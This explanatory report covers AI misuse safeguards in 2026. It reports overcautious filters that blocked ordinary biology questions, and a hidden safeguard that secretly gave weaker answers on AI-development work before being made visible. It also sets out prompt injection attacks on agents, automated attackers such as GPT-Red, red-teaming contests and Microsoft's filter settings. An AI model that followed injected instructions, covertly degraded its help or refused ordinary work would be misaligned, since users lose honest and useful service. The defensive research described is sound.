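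Anthropic's example came from gene therapy, which often uses modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell, using unpublished designs from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Mythos-class models, which had not been trained for the task, did better than sophisticated models built specifically for work on proteins. This was the simplest prediction of its kind, and much easier than designing a virus. But the same skill could help someone make a dangerous virus, and it is hard to tell from the wording of a request whether it is meant for therapy or harm.

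Beneficial biology research was hard to separate from dangerous research even before AI. Anthropic pointed out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic launched Fable with a crude filter because it estimated that waiting for a more precise one would delay the release by weeks or months, and it wanted people in other fields to be able to use the model. This made sense for programmers, but it hurt biologists most. Meanwhile, Anthropic's protein designers were using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and reported that it made parts of drug design about ten times faster. Nine of their 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. Anthropic chose these examples, but they give some idea of what outside scientists were missing.

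### What a fallback costs the user

When the filter flagged a biology question, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable, and the user saw a notice. A false positive therefore left the user with Opus's answer rather than no answer. The difference between the two models' answers is small for someone asking what a blood test result means, but it may be the only reason for someone designing a protein to use Fable, which cost about twice as much as Opus.

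Falling back to a weaker model makes a wide safety margin easier to justify, because each false positive does less harm. But as with the cybersecurity filter, someone with bad intentions may still get help from the weaker model. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5. False positives then did less harm, but people the filter had rightly flagged also got a more capable model.

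Fallback works less well when a model works on a long task by itself. In one of Anthropic's later tests, which had models operate a computer, Fable scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened. In most of the company's other tests, Opus took over and finished the work. Some users' sessions also stopped partway through a task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*.

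### "What is protein?" and the 5% figure

*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade to Opus. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, thought the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". In August, one observer joked that Fable still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

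Anthropic, by contrast, reported that fallbacks of all kinds occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions interrupted by mistake must be lower.

The complaints and the figure can both be accurate, because the figure is an average across everyone who used Fable. If 3% of sessions involved biology and the filter rerouted 90% of those, biology would account for fallbacks in only 2.7% of all sessions, but biologists would rarely get an answer from Fable. Anthropic did not publish how often the filter interrupts biology sessions, which is the figure a biologist would want.

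The figure is also hard to compare with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's January classifiers flagged, because that rate counted single exchanges rather than whole sessions. If a session has 20 exchanges and each has an independent 0.25% chance of a fallback, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or 4.9%. The January rate of 0.05% would give the same result over 100 exchanges. Without knowing session lengths, nobody can tell from these figures how much stricter the new filters were.

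By the time Understanding AI published its article, Fable was answering the protein question normally. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter, or the filter may have been inconsistent. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a biologist's earlier experience of such inconsistency in Claude Opus, which refused a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

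### A hidden limit on AI research

Users could see when the biology filter had intervened, but not when another safeguard did. That safeguard, described in Fable's system card, covered requests about developing the most advanced language models, including work such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the passage in which Anthropic gives its reasons. The company was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers building equally risky models without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers who worried it most were also the most willing to ignore those terms. Fable would therefore give such users deliberately weaker help. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal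 activations or making small changes to the model itself.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic did not mention the safeguard in its launch announcement. It listed three other areas in which requests would fall back to Opus, and promised to tell users whenever that happened. It also said that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which was not true of sessions that the hidden safeguard affected.

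AI researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models and writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even frustrating ones, but called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". A researcher who got poor advice from Fable could not know whether the model had reached its limit or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Critics also worried that outside evaluators might unknowingly test a degraded model and publish misleading results. Much safety research also involves training models, so it could easily resemble the work Anthropic wanted to hinder.

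Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while denying others the same help, so the most advanced work would continue and Anthropic's lead would grow. He said a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should do the opposite.

Anthropic argued for secrecy on the grounds that people can probe a visible filter, so it has to be broader than a hidden one. Someone who sees a notice after every blocked request can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. The automated jailbreaking technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 relies on this kind of feedback. A developer can respond by widening the filter's safety margin, but that blocks more innocent people. If a hidden filter just makes the answer a little worse,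 an attacker gets much less feedback.

This is a real advantage, but the argument applies at least as well to biological weapons and hacking, where Anthropic had chosen visible fallbacks. Hiding the filter also makes its mistakes harder to notice. Users could complain about the protein question because they saw the notice, but a researcher who got a subtly worse answer would not have known there was anything to report. Outsiders also could not check the 0.03% estimate. A narrow filter wrongly affects fewer people, but when it is hidden, everyone who works in the area has to wonder whether it affects them.

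Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, a day after the launch. It said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using Claude through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The restriction itself remained. Anthropic added a national security reason for it, saying it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries get more out of their AI chips, in a statement quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The reversal therefore addressed Lambert's main objection but not Howard's.

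### The August repair

Staff first spent several weeks rewriting the biology filter's constitution, the rules it is trained on, to describe in detail which harmless uses it should allow. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. They then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

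On 7 August Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Users could now get Fable's help with understanding symptoms, interpreting laboratory results and studying biology, and doctors could use it for more clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development.

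Anthropic could have reduced the number of blocks by no longer blocking some subjects, raising the classifier's threshold, or training the classifier to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately. Only the last reduces false positives without letting more risky requests through. The company said it had both narrowed the safety margin and made the classifier more accurate, but it did not say how much each change contributed.

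Anthropic's most important omission is the new filter's recall, the share of dangerous requests it blocks. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 150 from the same traffic. The number of blocks would fall by 85% whether those 150 included all ten dangerous requests or only five. Anthropic said only that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. In 2025, by contrast, it published what percentage of several sets of attacks and dangerous questions its then-new classifiers blocked.

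The announcement also gave no count of fallbacks before or after the change, and no results from attempts to jailbreak the new classifier. Anthropic had reason to withhold a detailed list of what the filter misses, since it would help attackers. But an overall recall figure on a private test set would reveal little to them and would show whether the company had made the filter more accurate or simply less strict.

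The 85% figure is ambiguous because Anthropic described it in two ways. In August, Anthropic said it was the reduction in biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the reduction in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description fits the fix better, because research questions remained blocked, but it suggests that working biologists saw a much smaller reduction. The September figure was also measured against the original launch, so it describes the same improvement as the August figure, not a further one.

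### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The November figures come from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Biology filter | Cybersecurity filter |
|---|---|---|
| June (Fable 5) | Reroutes almost all biology | Has a wide safety margin |
| July (Fable 5) | No announced change | New classifier flags more routine coding |
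| August (Fable 5) | About 85% fewer fallbacks than at launch | No announced change |
| September (Fable 5.1) | Keeps the August improvement | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session |
| November (Fable 5.2) | About 40% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic called the September change in cybersecurity a reduction in false positives, but part of it was a change of policy. The change allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic had deliberately blocked some of these searches in July, so allowing them made the filter narrower without necessarily making it more accurate. Anthropic also measured the reduction against Fable 5's previous safeguards, which presumably included the July classifier. If so, some of the improvement came from removing false positives that this classifier had added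 after Amazon's report.

The new filter was still stricter than the one on Opus 5. In Fable 5.1's system card, Anthropic said it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and that the filter would still block some harmless work. Anthropic also faced commercial pressure to loosen the filter. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

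Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks overall with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If the total covers only these two subjects, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three-quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1. Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks. But the September figure counts interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool, while the November figure covers several products, so the actual combined reduction may be quite different.

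Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5.2 were as robust as those on Fable 5.1. This claim is more useful than a report of fewer blocks alone, though Pogorelec reports no recall figure to support it. Most biology research still went to Opus 5, and penetration testing and exploit writing still went to Opus 4.8.

The Opus models were becoming more restrictive as they improved. In a September test reported on bede.im, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick and a colleague asked six models about a laboratory technique used to diagnose infections. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick gave the two best answers, both from open-weight models, 85%, and Opus 5's answer 75%. The test used one question marked by one person, so it can't be used to rank the models. But it shows that a researcher who is refused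 by one model can easily get a good answer from another.

### Checking the person instead of the question

A better classifier can reduce mistaken refusals but not eliminate them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a system that judges ambiguous requests only by their content will inevitably turn away some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. It proposes that developers detect such requests and then use verified information about the user.

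Anthropic had planned something similar since Fable's launch. It opened its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. They could use Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards suited to professional research, but kept its other safeguards. At first Anthropic admitted only American organisations. The program also covers Sonnet and Opus models, which matters now that Opus has stricter filters. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the program as recently expanded and invited organisations doing biomedical research to apply.

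The potential benefit to scientists is large. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half its designs worked in laboratory tests across 12 targets, compared with a typical success rate of 10–15%.

OpenAI has a comparable scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers less restricted models to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI first reviews each institution, including its biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can seriously hinder legitimate researchers.

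Vetting lets a developer keep a strict filter for the public while still letting approved scientists use the model. But it favours established institutions, and students, small companies and researchers in poorer countries may have trouble qualifying. Approved researchers could also misuse their access, so the developer still has to monitor their use.

### The release pause in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

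Some coverage confused this release pause with another decision in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. The release pause instead depends on the classifiers, and the quoted passage gives no end date for it.

Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as its predecessor's. Both statements can be true, because a filter that is adequate for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. But the passage doesn't specify what standard the classifiers failed to meet, or whether the weakness was in biology, cybersecurity or both. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the efforts to reduce false positives contributed to the weakness, and Anthropic will decide for itself when the classifiers are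 good enough.

The decision also reversed the company's approach to Fable 5. Anthropic had released that model in June with an overly broad filter because waiting for a better one would have taken weeks or months, but this time it chose to wait. A developer that uses a broad filter accepts false positives, and the filter may still fail against a determined attacker, which matters more as the model improves. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

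Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares, first listed earlier that month, rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about the release pause, though, because the essay also covered much else, including proposals for new laws.

Critics concerned about AI safety had already lost much of their trust in Anthropic. Days before the company's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considered even the standards Anthropic holds up as an example to the industry "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz also argued that by competing to build the most capable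 models, the company encourages its rivals to go faster too.

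## Prompt injection in AI agents: automated attackers and outside security teams

The filters against biological weapons and hacking protect other people from a malicious user. AI agents, which browse websites, read email and take actions for their users, also need safeguards that protect those users from attackers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads the instructions follows them against its user's interest.

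OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example attack on the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

### Protecting the user from a third party

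Several of the usual safeguards do little against prompt injection. The attacker needs no account, so the developer can't vet or ban them. The harmful text arrives through a tool, such as a web search or a calendar, so a classifier that checks only the user's messages misses it. The damage comes from an action the agent takes, which may look ordinary. A resignation letter, for example, contains no dangerous knowledge, and some users do want to send one. A safeguard therefore has to account for where an instruction came from and whether it serves the user's request.

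OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with several defences against injections.

| Defence | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads | Works much better against some attacks than others |
| Monitors and filters | Detect injections, with quick updates when new types appear | May miss unfamiliar attacks |
| Confirmations | Make the agent ask before consequential actions, such as purchases | The user may approve without checking |
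| Watch mode | Pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, if the user stops watching | The user has to stay at the screen |
| Limits on access | Restrict the agent's network connections and turn off ChatGPT's memory | The agent can do less |

The training teaches the model to rank instructions by their source (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). System instructions rank highest, followed by the application developer's, then the user's, and finally anything a tool returns.

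OpenAI tested the model behind ChatGPT agent without the other defences. It ignored 99.5% of the irrelevant or malicious instructions in a set of artificial text-only web pages. When it used a visual browser, it resisted 78% of attempts to steal information already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the information first. The better version of Operator, OpenAI's previous browsing agent, had resisted 80% and 75%. The model was therefore weakest against attacks that could leak private data, so the other defences had to stop the attacks it missed.

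Confirmations worked well for the most serious actions. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked the user for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. But many harmful actions are too small to justify a confirmation, and an agent that asked for one before every click would be useless.

Filters and other safeguards around the model can help a lot, but only if they are good. Anthropic tested its Claude browser extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques. Without these safeguards, 8.0% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The rate was 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

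Limits on access can still work after all other defences have failed. An agent that is logged out of a bank can't transfer money from it, whatever instructions the agent reads on a web page. Atlas has a logged-out mode for this reason, and OpenAI recommends it for any task that doesn't require the user's accounts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a stricter approach developed by Microsoft. FIDES uses information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what that data can influence, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

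Tech Digest reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to focus on reducing the impact of prompt injections because preventing every injection may never be possible. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and also considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### The American centre's test of ChatGPT agent

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had early access to ChatGPT agent, which helped its team understand how the system was built. In July 2025 the team attacked the released product and found two previously unknown, conventional software flaws. Under certain circumstances, they could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

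CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other security measures would block any attack. It then found it could get past those measures by also hijacking the agent with a prompt injection. The complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

CAISI's team included people with expertise in both conventional security and AI models, and it used ChatGPT agent to help find the software flaws. A conventional security team could have found the flaws but might well have dismissed them as harmless, as CAISI nearly did. A team that knew only AI models could have hijacked the agent but would have had little reason to look for the flaws in the underlying software that made the hijacking much more dangerous.

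Several cybersecurity organisations had tested the agent for prompt injection before its launch, alongside OpenAI's own red team. That work focused on ways to steal data, and the two flaws were still there when CAISI attacked the released product.

The fast repair is better evidence of how quickly OpenAI can fix ordinary software than of how well it can prevent injections. The attack depended on several weaknesses at once, so fixing one could have stopped it. OpenAI did not say what it changed or how many trials the 50% success rate was based on.

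### Public contests

While CAISI's small team studied one product in depth, Gray Swan runs public contests in which hundreds of people attack many agents. It held one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and awarded $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 ways, and about 62,000 succeeded. The researchers then turned the most effective attacks into a standard test for 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

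A second contest, in late 2025, focused on instructions hidden by third parties. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, the participant controlled part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read during an ordinary task. To succeed, the participant generally had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and conceal it from the user. In one scenario, the participant had to get an agent checking for urgent email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked what the agent did, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's reply revealed the attack.

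Participants broke every model, succeeding in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is a serious weakness if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The actual risk depended heavily on the task. Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results and failed at least once in each of the rest.

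The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they couldn't adapt an attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

The contest also showed that attacks that succeed against the most resistant models tend to work on other models. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a Chinese model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. Competing developers' models seem to share some weaknesses in how they follow instructions,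 so a company that learns of a successful attack on the most resistant model should assume that its own model is vulnerable too.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends red-teaming contests because people invent new attacks and tailor them to particular models, while a fixed test contains only old ones. Successful attacks in the late 2025 contest accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

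### OpenAI's automated attackers

Contests take weeks to run, and a model may change several times a year. By December 2025 OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to ordinary users, so its attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

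OpenAI found that this attacker could get the agent to carry out harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. The company trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked, improved the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users. After the update, the agent detected the resignation email and warned the user. OpenAI declined to say whether successful injections had measurably decreased overall, according to the BusinessGhana article *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

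OpenAI gave far more detail about GPT-Red, a stronger attacker it announced in July 2026. It built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. GPT-Red trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In each round, software chose an ordinary task, a defender and a malicious goal, such as leaking simulated private data. It also chose where GPT-Red could place the attack, usually in one tool result or a few unprotected files. GPT-Red then tried attacks on the defender and submitted its best one.

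GPT-Red gets a reward if its attack achieves the goal, unless the attack breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender gets a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, since it could otherwise resist every injection by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack, so OpenAI used several defenders with different weaknesses.

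OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. The company sorted a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also excluded some kinds of tasks, including all agentic coding, from the injection training to test whether the resistance carried over to them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because criminals could use it too.

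### How much GPT-5.6 improved

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections, in which the person talking to the model tries to override the developer's instructions. This figure excludes instructions hidden in emails and web pages, which are the main danger for agents. OpenAI also reports that, on its hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

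To test resistance to hidden instructions, OpenAI built an internal copy of the late 2025 contest and had GPT-Red attack each model from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. The test left out the monitors and other safeguards around the model, so the rate for the finished product should be lower. GPT-5.6 did worse on attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, defending itself in more than half the cases in every category but never in more than 89%. These tests were deliberately hard, and grading errors in some of them made a perfect score impossible. Still, they are a better guide than the 0.05% figure to how the model will cope with new attacks.

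OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. Most of these tests measure one OpenAI model against another. Wallace and colleagues also reran the attacks that people had written for the 2025 contest, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, but those attacks were months old and the people who wrote them had never attacked GPT-5.6.

In the recreated contest, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. Its lead came partly from special training and partly from repeated access to the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 first.

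GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a close simulation to practise on. It got the real agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that an automated attacker can do damage outside its training environment, at least when someone gives it a realistic copy of the target.

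### Why the published scores are hard to compare

Developers vary widely in how much they publish about prompt injection. VentureBeat compared their documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 one score, which covered known attacks through connected services such as email. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Even the more detailed results don't measure the same thing, as these examples from 2025 and 2026 show.

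| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards around the model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, automated attacker | 100 per environment | On | 1.4% of all attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use with extended reasoning | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | On | 57.1% |
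| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Copy of the Gray Swan contest, attacked by GPT-Red | Repeated | Off | Below 4%, averaged over attempts |

Prompt injection success rates against Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, according to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The coding result alone would make the problem look solved. The number of attempts also makes a big difference, since an attacker may need only one success.

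Some developers count successful attempts, while others count scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is a share of attempts, and it doesn't show how the successes were distributed across environments. If they were spread evenly and independently, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed in about 76% of environments, but if they were all concentrated in a few environments, the rest would be safe.

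Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July 2026, has the most impressive result. No attack on its browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. On Gray Swan's more general test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's browser agent has probably become much safer, but these results cannot show whether it is safer than OpenAI's. That would require an outside group to attack both finished products with the same attacker, goals and number of attempts.

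### What automation can and cannot yet replace

Automated attackers can produce more attacks than people can. Human testers alone could not have given OpenAI enough varied training material for GPT-5.6. Automated tests are also easy to repeat, as with Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, so OpenAI can check every new model for weaknesses found in earlier ones.

It is less clear that programs can find kinds of attack that people would miss. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, which imitates the model's own written reasoning and worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time. But other researchers discovered it independently at around the same time, and people in the late 2025 contest used it in nearly 14,000 submissions. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. OpenAI says its Atlas attacker also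 found strategies that had appeared neither in its human red-teaming nor in outside reports. That is better evidence, but the company has described few of these strategies. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

OpenAI has also not shown that GPT-Red can replace testers who understand the whole product. People choose its goals and decide which text it may change, and it receives no reward for finding a flaw in the software that connects an agent to a user's other accounts. The attack that CAISI found in 2025 would have been outside GPT-Red's training rules. A future automated attacker might have broader rules and access to the product's code, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a successful attack.

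OpenAI continues to use human and outside red teams alongside GPT-Red. It also plans to update its automated system with techniques it observes in real attacks. A person would then need to discover a new kind of attack only once, and the system could try variations of it on every later model.

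## Microsoft's configurable content filters and in-house red team

Many companies that sell AI products don't train their own models but rent one through a cloud service such as Microsoft Foundry, which hosts models from OpenAI and other developers. Up to three companies share responsibility for safety: the developer that trained the model, the cloud provider that runs a filter on it, and the company that builds the product. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote detailed policies for the filters on their own models. Microsoft's filter has to serve games studios, banks and hospitals, so Microsoft lets customers adjust it.

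### What the filter blocks by default

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes classifiers that look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They rate the severity of each text as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the filter blocks requests and answers rated medium or high. None of the four categories specifically covers biological weapons or hacking, so the filter can't replace the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI run.

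The ratings depend on the context as well as the subject, as Microsoft's definitions for self-harm show.

| Severity | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Statistics, medical information, first aid | Allow |
| Low | Seeking professional help, suicide in fiction, instructions for drastic weight loss | Allow |
| Medium | Wishing to harm oneself, advice on how to do it, mocking survivors | Block |
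| High | Methods of suicide, praise of suicide | Block |

Microsoft turns on separate detectors for jailbreaks, copyrighted text and copied code by default. The detector for prompt injections hidden in documents is off by default, and customers who turn it on must also mark which parts of the prompt are documents. So if a company connects a model to its email and keeps the default settings, no Microsoft filter checks for hidden instructions.

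According to Microsoft's setup guide, the harm classifiers check only the user's latest message in an ordinary chat. They may therefore miss a request spread over several messages. Microsoft trained and tested the classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that their quality may vary in other languages, such as Arabic and Hindi, and tells customers to do their own testing.

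### What customers can change

Every customer can choose the lowest severity that the filter blocks, separately for each category and for requests and answers. Customers can also add lists of forbidden words and switch the jailbreak and copyright detectors on or off. They need Microsoft's approval to turn a harm filter off or to have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft says nobody can currently become one. For most companies, then, even the loosest setting blocks everything rated high severity.

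The names of the settings are easy to misread. A low threshold is the strictest, because it blocks content of low, medium and high severity. But Microsoft's overview labels the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive", and the setup guide advises customers who want to start strictly to choose higher thresholds. Someone configuring an app for children could follow this advice and end up with the loosest filter. They could catch the error by sending a few test messages of known severity.

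In late 2025, Microsoft renamed its content filters "guardrails" and extended them to agents (Microsoft, 2025). They can now scan the user's request, the data an agent sends to a tool, the tool's response and the final answer, although the agent features are still in preview. A guardrail that a customer assigns to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. One team could therefore accidentally undo another team's strict filter on a model by giving an agent a looser one.

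Each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is barely noticeable in a chat with two checks. An agent that uses five tools in sequence would need 12 checks, adding 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. That delay gives a company some reason to leave the tool checks off, even though they are the best placed to catch a prompt injection before the agent acts on it.

### Configuring a medical-advice service

Suppose a company uses an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud to answer patients' questions. The company's figures are invented, but the severity definitions are Microsoft's.

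With the default settings, a patient who writes about wanting to die may get an error message instead of help. Microsoft rates seeking professional help as low severity and expressing a wish for suicide as medium, but many patients do both in the same message. Explicit descriptions of sexual activity are also rated medium, so the filter might block a frank question about pain during sex. Even a filter set to block only high-severity content could block a 15-year-old's question about contraception, because Microsoft rates any "potential reference to underage sex" as high.

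The same filter is also too lenient for this service. It allows instructions for drastic weight loss, which could harm a patient with an eating disorder, and none of its harm categories covers a wrong dose. Microsoft offers a detector that checks whether an answer agrees with documents the company supplies, but it is off by default and can't verify that the documents are right.

Customers have reported similar problems. Müller (2025) complained on Microsoft's support forum that the self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of clinical psychology sessions, although the users were licensed clinicians and the patients had consented. Microsoft's support staff had forwarded the request for an exception, but Müller had seen no change.

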